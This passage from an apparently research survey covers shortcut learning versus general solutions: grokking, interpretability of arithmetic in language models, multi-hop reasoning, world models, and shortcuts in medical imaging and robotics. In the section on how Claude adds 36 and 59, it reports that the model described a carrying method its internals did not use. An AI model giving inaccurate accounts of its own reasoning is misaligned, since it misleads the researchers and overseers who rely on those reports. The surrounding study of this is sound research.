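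Varma and colleagues derived predictions from their account and tested them on addition with a modulus of 113:

- **Cost of each circuit.** They obtained purely memorising networks by training on random labels. The more data these networks had, the larger the parameters they needed for a given confidence. Networks that relied on the general circuit showed no such increase, though the results varied considerably between runs.
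- **Ungrokking.** They trained a network on the full table until it was perfect, then continued training on a small part of it. Below a certain size, test accuracy collapsed to almost zero. The threshold was sharp and nearly the same for all strengths of weight decay.
- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient and might coexist. In at least 6 of 200 runs, test accuracy rose late in training and ended at an intermediate level, such as 83%.

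Ungrokking is the most convincing result. As the account predicts, the network loses the rule it had learned, even though every example in the reduced training set still fits that rule. Semi-grokking is weaker evidence because the account allows it but doesn't require it, and Varma and colleagues suspect that many of those runs would have generalised fully with more training.

The account is incomplete because grokking can happen without weight decay, as it did in the million-step run by Power and colleagues. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent has some other tendency towards small parameters, but they didn't test this. They also don't explain why the general circuit takes longer to learn.

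### When the general solution wins

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* measured how much small transformers can store and found that having enough capacity to memorise the training data isn't sufficient for grokking. On modular division, some of the smaller models generalised without delay even though they could have memorised the whole training set.

The relative speed of memorisation and generalisation was a better guide. The study measured how long models of each size took to do each. The size at which the two times were equal correlated with the size at which grokking began, across several moduli and training settings. If a model can find the rule before it finishes memorising, it doesn't go through a separate memorising phase first. The evidence is a correlation on one family of tasks, but it explains why a model with enough capacity to memorise doesn't always do so.

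*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) addresses the length of the delay. Let $N_\text{mem}$ and $N_\text{gen}$ be the sums of squared weights in the memorising and general solutions, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay. If weight decay were the only force acting, each step would multiply every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$, and getting from one solution to the other would take about

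$$\frac{\ln(N_\text{mem}/N_\text{gen})}{2\eta\lambda}$$

steps. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, a tenfold reduction takes about 1,150 steps. The measured delays did grow linearly with the logarithm of the ratio between the norms, for both addition and multiplication.

In sparse parity, the answer depends on whether a few particular bits contain an odd number of ones. The paper found no grokking on this task and attributes this to the lack of a large gap between the norms. But Varma and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Merrill and colleagues that did observe grokking on sparse parity, so the gap must depend on the network and training settings as well as the task.

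The network's design can also make the general solution easier to reach. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) proved that a network whose units compute sines can add any fixed number of terms exactly with two hidden units. With the usual ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, the number of hidden units needed grows in proportion to the number of terms. In the paper's experiments, the sine networks also generalised better, including to longer sums. Choosing sine units requires knowing in advance that the task is periodic, and for most tasks nobody knows the relevant structure beforehand.

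### The Clock and the Pizza

Other networks with perfect accuracy add in a different way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition with a modulus of 59. Some used the algorithm Nanda and colleagues found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, while others used a different one, called the Pizza.

The Pizza algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but it then takes the point halfway between $a$ and $b$. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line gives the answer. The lines divide the circle into slices like those of a pizza. If $a$ and $b$ are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre, where all the lines meet and the answer is hard to read. The scores for a possible answer $c$ are

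$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

Researchers can tell the Pizza algorithm from the Clock algorithm because the extra factor in the Pizza formula makes its confidence depend on the distance between the inputs. In one network, Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles and compared the outputs with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation and the Clock formula 75%.

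That network got only 33% of the pairs right when it used just one of its circles, so a single Pizza is a heuristic that fails on many inputs. The full network gets every pair right by combining several Pizzas, each with a different frequency. Pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A general solution can therefore consist of heuristics that would each fail alone, and finding a heuristic inside a network doesn't prove that the network as a whole uses a shortcut.

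The design of the network influences which algorithm it learns. The Clock must multiply coordinates, which attention can do, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary layers compute easily. When Zhong and colleagues gradually replaced attention with a fixed average, the networks switched from Clock to Pizza at a fairly sharp threshold. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes other variants built from square waves instead of cosines, and proves that these also reach perfect accuracy as the network becomes very wide.

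Most of the networks in *The Clock and the Pizza* may use neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future work. A perfect score on the whole table proves that a network has a general solution, but researchers have to look inside the network to identify its algorithm.

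### Shortcuts that can be exact

The word "shortcut" has a different meaning in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022). An automaton is a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads a sequence. A light switch, for example, has two states and two inputs, "press" and "do nothing". The obvious way to find its final state is to go through the inputs one at a time, but a transformer has far fewer layers than a long sequence has inputs. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the sequence length.

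Such a solution can be right on every sequence. For the light switch, one layer can count the presses and then check whether the count is odd. For any automaton, a network can work out what each pair of neighbouring inputs does to every possible state, then combine the pairs into fours, and so on. A sequence of 100 inputs takes seven rounds. Liu and colleagues proved that a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the sequence length is always enough, and that many automata need only a fixed number. An exact solution is general and not a shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' sense, because it doesn't rely on any cue.

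The trained networks were less reliable. The best of 20 transformer runs on each of the 19 automata tested reached over 99% accuracy on new sequences of 100 inputs, but training was unstable. The transformers saw at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of those possible, so they can't have memorised every possible sequence. But accuracy fell when Liu and colleagues made presses more or less common than in training, and fell sharply on longer sequences.

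The light switch results fit a network that counts the presses but has learned whether a count is odd or even only for familiar counts. If each input is a press with a probability of one half, 100 inputs contain about 50 presses, and 75 or more occur less than once in three million sequences. The network has almost certainly never seen such a count in training, but such counts are common at test if 80% of the inputs are presses. This partly learned version of an exact method is a shortcut in the usual sense.

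Recurrent networks, which process the inputs one at a time, stayed perfectly accurate in these tests. Transformers did too when Liu and colleagues trained them to write down each state before moving on and biased them towards recent inputs. Both methods are slower, but they don't depend on how common a particular count is.

### The same logic problems, sampled in two ways

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar failure in BERT. Each problem consists of facts, rules and a query. For example, Alice is kind, anyone kind is happy, and anyone happy and rich is famous. The query "Alice is happy" is true, while "Alice is famous" counts as false because it can't be proved. The ordinary meanings of the adjectives don't affect the answer, so a model needs no knowledge of the world. The known algorithm applies every rule whose conditions are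 met, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats.

Zhang and colleagues first set BERT's parameters by hand so that each layer performs one round of this algorithm. This version solved every problem of up to ten steps, which proves that BERT can represent the general solution. They then trained ordinary copies of BERT on 560,000 problems, generated in one of two ways. The "rules first" method picks random facts and rules and works out which statements are true. The "answers first" method decides which statements are true and then picks facts and rules that fit. Both methods can produce any problem in the set, but with different frequencies. The table gives percentage accuracy by number of reasoning steps.

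| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Answers first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

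Part of the explanation is that the number of rules in a problem is an unintended cue to its answer. With more rules, more statements can be proved, so the answer is more likely to be "true". Among rules-first problems with 80 rules, 93% of the answers are true. Zhang and colleagues built a version of the training data in which the number of rules gave almost no information about the answer. Training on this version raised BERT's score on the six-step answers-first problems from 57% to 68%.

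They also tested the original rules-first model on the balanced problems, where its accuracy at six steps fell from 95.5% to 88.3%. They argue that only reliance on the number of rules can explain this drop. But the balanced problems may also be somewhat harder, since the model trained on balanced problems scored 94.4% on them and 97.0% on the original ones. Subtracting this 2.6-point difference from the 7.2-point drop leaves 4.6 points as a better estimate of the cue's effect.

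Removing all such cues is impractical. If a share $p$ of the problems with some feature has the same answer, balancing them by discarding problems requires a starting set at least $1/(2(1-p))$ times as large as the balanced one. Of the problems with 15 facts, 90.8% are true, so the starting set must be 5.5 times as large. Adding a condition on the average length of the rules raises the share to 97.5% and the factor to 20. Also fixing the number of rules raises the factor to 56. These cues follow from logic itself, unlike those that crowd workers left in language inference datasets, because an extra rule can make a statement provable but never unprovable.

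Zhang and colleagues' figures support a narrower claim than their conclusion that BERT has not learned to reason. The rules-first model was still 99.3% accurate on two-step problems from the other sample, so it may have learned to follow short chains and used cues for longer ones. They also trained for only 20 epochs, so the experiment doesn't rule out a late change like that seen in grokking.

### From small networks to large ones

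Large models may not learn in the same way. Nanda and colleagues' network went through its 3,830 training pairs 40,000 times, whereas a language model goes through much of its training text only once or a few times. *Omnigrok* (2022) did produce grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and needed an unusual training setup.

Modular addition also allows an unusually clear distinction between memorising answers and learning the rule. Varma and colleagues point out that their account relies on two distinct groups of circuits, with nothing in between. They expect a language model to contain many kinds of circuit, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, which differ widely in efficiency and speed of learning. Gradual improvement in such a model could consist of many small transitions or involve none.

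The small cases are more useful for checking how researchers interpret evidence. In modular addition, a circuit was already forming while test accuracy stayed flat, and networks with equal accuracy used different algorithms. It is therefore unsafe to infer from flat accuracy that a large model is learning nothing, or from equal accuracy that two large models use the same algorithm, and such inferences are harder to check in large models. The hand-built BERT similarly shows that training may not find an algorithm even when the network can represent it.

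This work is hard to repeat on large models mainly because researchers don't know what to look for. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to understand one layer, even though they could tell from the mathematics of the task to look for circles and frequencies. Arithmetic in language models is a natural next case because its algorithms are also known, but those models learned it alongside everything else in their training text.

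## Evidence from inside large language models

To find out how a large language model reaches an answer, researchers must first identify which parts of the model contribute to it. They have used largely the same methods to study arithmetic, factual questions and board games.

### Telling presence from use

A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with MLP layers, which process the information at each token. Activation patching tests whether one of these components affects an answer. Suppose a model correctly completes "226 − 68 =" with 158. Researchers run it on "21 + 17 =" and save its activations (the numbers its components output). They run the first prompt again, but replace one component's activations with the saved ones. If 158 becomes less probable, or 38 more probable, the component affects the answer. Ablation is a cruder test that sets a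 component's activations to zero or to their average over many prompts.

Probing is another name for decoding, which Hermann and Lampinen used to read shapes and colours from a network's activations. It shows that information is present but not whether the model uses it. For example, if the activations contain a number's last digit, a probe can also read from them whether the number is odd or even, whether or not anything later in the model depends on that. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) also point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that when a probe can read several descriptions of a situation from the same activations, it can't identify the one the model relies on. To show that the model uses information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

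An attribution graph traces a single answer back through a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a more readable replacement for the MLP layers, with 30 million "features" that often represent one recognisable concept. A graph of these features is only a hypothesis about Claude, so the researchers test it by suppressing or activating features in Claude itself. They gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried and mostly present the successes, so their cases show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is.

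### Neurons that respond to number patterns

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four open models add, subtract, multiply and divide. Patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the later MLP layers produce the answer. For each operation, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to account for most of this computation.

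They measured how much of the model's behaviour a circuit explains with

$$F = \frac{s_\text{circuit} - s_\text{none}}{s_\text{full} - s_\text{none}},$$

where $s$ is the model's score for the correct answer divided by its highest score for any answer. The three values of $s$ come from the circuit alone, from the model with every component ablated, and from the full model. The circuit of attention heads and MLP layers averaged 0.96, which the researchers describe as 96% of the model's performance. This isn't the same as 96% accuracy, because a circuit that always ranked the right answer a close second would also get a value near 1.

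Many of the neurons respond to a simple pattern. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and makes all answers in that range more likely. Others respond to a property of one number, such as being even. Each neuron adds a little support to some answers, and the correct answer gets the most in total. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the important neurons to a type of pattern, although they had defined the types by looking at such neurons.

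Ablation provides stronger evidence. On prompts that fit the pattern of one type of neuron, removing all neurons of that type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points from 95%. Accuracy fell less on other prompts. In another test, removing 25 neurons per layer whose patterns matched the particular prompt brought Pythia-6.9B's accuracy close to zero. Removing the same number of random heuristic neurons lowered it far less.

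Pythia's developers published copies of the model from different stages of training, so Nikankin and colleagues could also check whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. They found no sign of one. The heuristics were already the main mechanism in the first copy that was good at arithmetic, and they grew gradually. This differs from grokking on modular addition, where a general circuit replaces memorised answers.

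### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They found that three models place each number $a$ on a generalised helix, made up of a straight line and four circles:

$$\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\Big] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

Adding $T$ to a number returns it to the same point on that circle. They argue that the models add numbers by rotating these circles, using the Clock algorithm known from small networks.

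For 36 + 59, the position on the period-10 circle moves by 6/10 and then 9/10 of a turn, ending at 5/10, so the last digit is 5. On the period-100 circle it moves by 36/100 and then 59/100, ending at 95/100. In principle the period-100 circle alone identifies 95, but 94 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees away and easy to confuse with it. On the period-10 circle they are 36 degrees away. The period-100 circle is still needed to separate 95 from 85, which share a point on the period-10 circle. The straight line separates sums that differ by 100, such as 30 and 130.

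To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in values from their formula in place of a number's real activations. In GPT-J, this restored 86% as much of the correct answer's score as patching in the real activations did. A polynomial with the same number of terms restored 37% as much, and a helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no comparable effect. These results are strong evidence that GPT-J uses the helix to represent the numbers it adds.

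The evidence for the Clock algorithm is weaker. MLP layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J turn the helices for the two numbers into a helix for their sum, and later layers convert it into the answer, but Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate how the model forms the sum. Other methods would also be expected to produce a helix for the sum, since the model represents numbers as helices. They accept that the Clock may be only one of several methods working together.

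### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found two main paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku for the same sum:

1. **Rough size.** Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
2. **Last digit.** Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature that acts like an entry in a memorised table, and from there to a sum ending in 5.

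The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the paths combine to give 95. Neither path is enough by itself, but together they give the right answer whenever the last digit is right and the rough estimate is less than 5 from the true sum.

When asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the graph showed no such procedure. Researchers who rely on a model's description of its method could therefore be misled, even about a simple sum.

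The last-digit feature also works outside sums written with a plus sign, so it is evidently not a memorised response to one kind of prompt. In a list of references, the journal *Polymer*, founded in 1960, appears with volume 36, and Claude predicts the year 1995. This amounts to adding 36 to 1959, so it needs the same table entry, for numbers ending in 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

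### Whether the three accounts conflict

| | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark | Lindsey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and 70B | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Numbers | Up to 1,000 in Llama 3 8B, four operations | 0 to 99, mainly addition | 0 to 99, addition |
| What they describe | Neurons | Representation of numbers | Features in a replacement model |
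| Main causal test | Remove neurons that match the prompt | Patch in a fitted helix | Swap a last-digit feature |

The accounts mostly describe the same computation at different levels. A neuron that responds to even numbers can detect them using the circle with period 2, and Claude's two paths resemble the circles with periods 100 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark also modelled the inputs of GPT-J's important neurons as combinations of these circles and lines. GPT-J kept about 75% of its performance when the modelled inputs replaced the real ones.

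They disagree about whether this amounts to a single algorithm. An exact Clock would get every two-digit sum right, but GPT-J got 80.5% right and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%. Either noise in an otherwise general method or gaps in a set of heuristics could cause such errors. Nikankin and colleagues found that prompts with wrong answers had more matching neurons than those with right answers, but that these neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support. This suggests that the errors come from weak or unreliable heuristics, not missing ones. The helix also fits other operations less well. For integer division and for multiplying by 1.5, it restored less of the correct answer's score than a general-purpose summary of the activations without trigonometry. A description that works for addition may therefore not cover all arithmetic.

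### Answers that skip the middle step

Models can also answer some factual questions either directly or through an intermediate step. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model can first identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a prompt increases the model's internal recall of Stevie Wonder, and whether increasing this recall helps the model use what it knows about his mother. For some types of question, they found both effects in over 80% of prompts. On average, the evidence was substantial for the first step but moderate for the second. Larger models were better at the first step but not clearly better at the second.

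A correct answer to a two-step question isn't alone evidence that a model performed either step. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, so the answer is the United States, but a model could also give this answer because her name and the country often occur together in text. The paper therefore proposes leaving out questions that a model could answer from such associations or by guessing from the type of question alone.

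The survey by Pan and colleagues describes a study in which removing questions with direct shortcuts reduced performance by nearly a factor of three. They conclude that much of the apparent reasoning is illusory. However, the remaining questions may also involve less familiar facts, which could explain some of the drop. The same study found better evidence inside the models, which formed an internal representation of the intermediate fact when they reasoned in two steps but not when they used a shortcut.

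The survey also describes a failure unrelated to shortcuts. A model can store both facts but fail to combine them. It has a fixed number of layers, and if it identifies the intermediate fact too late, too few remain for the second step. Biran and colleagues corrected some of these errors by feeding activations from later layers back into earlier ones.

A single answer can also come from both reasoning and a shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found one path inside the model from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step affects the answer.

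### Streets that don't exist

Researchers can also test for a general solution without examining a model's internals, by checking whether its behaviour fits the structure behind its training data. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show why checking only the next step isn't enough. For example, a game might have players drop disks into seven columns, each of which holds 1,000, until all are full. A program that picks a column at random, without looking at the board, would make a legal move in over 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

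They therefore compare longer continuations. Two sequences that lead to the same position should allow the same continuations (compression). If they lead to different positions, at least one continuation should be allowed after one sequence but not the other (distinction). The random program fails the distinction test because it treats all positions alike.

Researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models almost always chose a valid next turn and usually found the shortest route, and their activations seemed to contain the taxi's current location. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' output contained impossible streets, and the models' route planning broke down when the taxi had to take detours.

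A language model gives every turn at least a tiny probability, so the tests need a cut-off to decide which turns count as allowed. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) criticises such cut-offs as sensitive. The failure on detours doesn't depend on the cut-off, so it is the more convincing result.

### Orbits without Newton

In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. A model that had learned Newton's laws should learn this task easily, but the transformer's predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for formulas that fitted these predictions, they got a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. The same method recovered the right law from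 a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

The false laws are weaker evidence than they seem. Newton's law gives the force as $F = Gm_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ is the planet's mass, $m_2$ the sun's mass and $r$ the distance between them. The planet's acceleration is

$$\frac{F}{m_1} = \frac{Gm_2}{r^2},$$

which doesn't depend on its own mass, so its orbit reveals almost nothing about that mass. Even a model that had learned Newton's laws from orbits might therefore get the size of the force wrong. This explains less of the failure on our own solar system, where fine-tuning included 1% of the true forces and so gave the model some information about each planet's mass.

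The result also leaves open whether the model represents the relevant quantities somewhere. It shows that brief fine-tuning didn't use them, which is what matters to someone adapting the model to a new task.

### The Othello dispute

In Othello, players place pieces on a 64-square board and turn over the opponent's pieces. Researchers have trained transformers on lists of moves alone and asked whether the models keep track of the board. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* describes a dispute over the answer. Work from 2023 argues that simple probes can read the board from the activations and that this information affects the model's moves, but in 2024 jylin04 and colleagues found the model's representation of the board to be fragmented and called it a bag of heuristics.

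These findings are compatible, because a model can use many separate rules to calculate the state of each square and then use the result to choose a move. The main disagreement is over whether the rules cover unusual games as well as ordinary ones.

Vafa and colleagues' 2025 results suggest that Othello models don't fully track the board. When fine-tuned to output the board, the models often produced wrong boards that still allowed exactly the same next moves as the true ones. They had kept enough of the board to choose a legal move, but not enough for the whole game, since two boards with the same legal moves now can have different ones later.

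### Whether enough heuristics make a general solution

On a limited range of numbers, a set of heuristics can be a general solution if it leaves no gaps. Nikankin and colleagues accept that heuristics could be enough to predict legal moves in a board game, but think that no heuristic is likely to work for all arithmetic results. That doesn't rule out a combination that works. Claude's rough estimate and last digit are each inadequate alone, but together they can be exact. In small networks, several Pizza circuits that each fail on many inputs also combine to add every pair correctly.

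The case against the heuristics being a general method becomes stronger as the numbers grow, because the estimate must always be less than 5 from the true sum. The allowed error is 5% for a sum of 100 but 0.0005% for a sum of a million. The school method works for numbers of any length with only a table of single-digit sums and a rule for carrying. A model could get the same advantage by splitting long numbers into short pieces and using its heuristics on each piece. Whether the whole method is general would then depend on how the model combines the pieces and handles carrying, which these studies didn't test.

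Llama 3.1 8B got about 200 of the 10,000 two-digit sums wrong, so it had no fully general solution even for these sums, at least when it had to answer immediately. Transformers can do much better, as *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) reports 99.9999% accuracy for small models trained specifically for addition and subtraction.

The pattern of errors can help identify the method. An answer of 85 to 36 + 59 could come from a poor estimate or a forgotten carry. But 31 + 62 involves no carrying, so a wrong answer of 83 would point to a poor estimate.

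Changing the notation is another test, because a general method for addition should also work when the numbers are written as words. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether the same neurons handle arithmetic in symbols, text and code. Overlap between neurons isn't enough to show that two circuits work the same way, since they can share parts and use them differently. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) therefore also measures cross-task faithfulness, a causal test of how well the circuit for one task supports another.

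Such tests would be especially useful for reasoning models, which can break a long sum into many short ones. The circuits described here come from older models that answered immediately, so they may explain a single step but not how a reasoning model chooses and combines the steps.

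## Shortcuts in medicine, robotics and autonomous agents

Outside the laboratory, nobody plants the cue that a model uses as a shortcut, so someone has to discover it, perhaps after the model has gone into use. Mistakes are also more serious than on a benchmark such as HANS, where they only lower a score. A wrong answer about a tumour can lead to a patient getting the wrong drug.

### X-rays that reveal their hospital

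The classic case is a pneumonia detector. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They used X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana only for testing. The three sources supplied 158,323 images in total. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed signs of pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the images from the other two sources.

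They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without. Random guessing gives 0.5. On the combined NIH and Mount Sinai data, a rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one has an AUC of 0.86. A network trained on both sources reached 0.93 on new X-rays from the same hospitals but only 0.82 on those from Indiana. The exact size of this drop is uncertain because the Indiana set contained only about 40 X-rays with pneumonia.

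Zech and colleagues looked for the cue by training a network to name the hospital system an X-ray came from, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. This proved only that the cue was available, so they also resampled the training data to vary only the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals. When the rates were equal, the pneumonia network did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals. When pneumonia was ten times as common at one hospital, it scored higher at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict the disease.

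*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) studied detectors whose developers had often taken X-rays of infected patients from one source and those of uninfected patients from another, so any trace of the source revealed the diagnosis. The detectors appeared accurate but failed at new hospitals. They relied on features of the image other than signs of disease, whereas some language models can answer medical questions with no image.

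DeGrave and colleagues found the cues with methods that highlight which parts of an image affect the model's answer, and with generative networks that redraw an X-ray to resemble the other class. If the redrawn version differs in a text label at the edge but not in the lungs, the label is probably a cue. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* mentions text annotations and patient positioning as typical cues. It also gives shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models.

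Cropping the image to the lungs removes the labels but not every cue. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux did this and found that their model relied on areas radiologists also considered important. They still found signs of bias from the source of the images, possibly because some cues cover the whole picture. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether networks that respond to one kind of cue could separate infected from uninfected patients. Sharpness and contrast were enough in COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

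DeGrave and colleagues point out that testing at a new hospital isn't always enough either, because a shortcut may work there too. If staff everywhere X-ray the sickest patients lying in bed, a model that relies on positioning will pass the test at each new hospital but fail on a very sick patient who is standing.

### Predicting mutations from tumour slides

Neural networks trained on microscope images of thin, stained tumour slices can easily identify which hospital submitted a slide and use that to predict how the patient will fare, according to UChicago Medicine's *Artificial intelligence models to analyze cancer images can take shortcuts*. If a hospital that treats mainly minority patients has had poor outcomes, the network may predict a poor outcome for the hospital's next patient whatever the tumour looks like.

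In a 2026 study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues examined a cue that comes from the disease itself. They tested leading methods for predicting biomarkers from slides. A biomarker is a measurable feature of a tumour, such as a mutation, that helps doctors choose a treatment. Finding one normally takes a laboratory test, so predicting it from a slide would be faster and cheaper. The study covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026).

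The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology* uses mutations in the BRAF gene as an example of shortcut learning. These mutations often occur with microsatellite instability (MSI), a condition in which faulty DNA repair leaves many errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA. A model can learn to recognise MSI and predict a BRAF mutation from it, but its predictions are then good only where the two occur together.

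Stratified testing exposes this by measuring performance separately in cases with and without the suspected cue. In an invented dataset of 1,000 colorectal tumours, BRAF is mutated in 120 of the 200 tumours with MSI and in 40 of the 800 without it. Model A answers "mutated" whenever it detects MSI. It gets 75% of the mutated tumours right and 90% of the others, so its balanced accuracy (the average of the two) is 83%. Model B responds to effects of the BRAF mutation itself and gets 83% of each kind right.

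| Tumours tested | BRAF mutated | Not mutated | Model A, balanced accuracy | Model B, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 160 | 840 | 83% | 83% |
| 200 with MSI | 120 | 80 | 50% | 83% |
| 800 without MSI | 40 | 760 | 50% | 83% |

Within each group, Model A gives every tumour the same answer, so it does no better than guessing. Doctors can need the result within a single group. In colorectal tumours with MSI, for example, a BRAF mutation suggests that the cancer does not come from Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition. Testing the model at another hospital would probably not reveal the fault, because BRAF mutations and MSI occur together there too.

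The Warwick researchers also tested real models within single groups, such as only high-grade breast cancers (those that look very abnormal to a pathologist) or only tumours with MSI, and accuracy fell substantially. They conclude that the models depend on shortcuts that stop working once related factors are held constant.

Part of a drop like this can have other causes. Small groups give noisy results. Model B's accuracy on the 40 mutated tumours without MSI has a standard error of about 6 points, and dividing them equally among four grades would double the standard error within each grade. If the mutation makes tumours more aggressive, a high grade is also partly an effect of the mutation, so testing within one grade removes a real effect as well as confounding. A model that fails such a test can't tell this mutation from other causes of a high grade. That is a serious fault in a model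 meant to detect one mutation, but the model may still have learned something true about the tumour. A model can also pass and still rely on a factor that nobody recorded.

The Warwick researchers also compared the models with tumour grade alone, which pathologists already assess. For certain biomarkers, the models scored just over 80% and grade alone scored around 75%, so the models scored only about five points higher than information the doctor already has. Even that difference could come from MSI or another related factor. Kim Branson of the drug company GSK, a co-author, argues that a model which adds no information beyond grade has only automated a shortcut. To test whether a model adds information, researchers should compare predictions from grade alone with predictions from grade and the slide together. A model could match grade's overall accuracy but be right about different patients,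 in which case combining them would help.

According to the study, these tools still have uses in research, screening and triage, where a correlation that usually holds may be good enough, but not as replacements for molecular tests.

### Robots trained on pooled recordings

A generalist robot policy is a network that controls a robot across many tasks, usually from camera images and a written instruction. It learns by imitating recorded demonstrations, which developers pool from many laboratories. Xing and colleagues argue in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) that this pooling creates shortcuts. They blame too little variety within each laboratory's recordings and fragmentation, meaning large differences between laboratories.

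A simple calculation shows how the two work together. Suppose two laboratories contribute equal numbers of recordings. The target object's position matters for the task and the camera's position doesn't. Within each laboratory the two are unrelated, and both vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the laboratories' averages differ by $\Delta$ on both, the correlation between them in the pooled data has a size of

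$$\rho = \frac{\Delta^2}{\Delta^2 + 4\sigma^2}.$$

If $\Delta$ equals $\sigma$, the correlation is 0.2. If $\Delta$ is six times $\sigma$, it is 0.9, and a policy can largely infer from the camera's position where to reach. It will then reach for the wrong place when someone moves the camera. Nobody would find this cue by checking each laboratory's recordings separately, because it exists only in the pooled data.

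The pneumonia data had the same structure. The hospitals differed both in how their X-rays looked and in how common pneumonia was, so a model trained on the pooled data could use the hospital as a cue for the disease.

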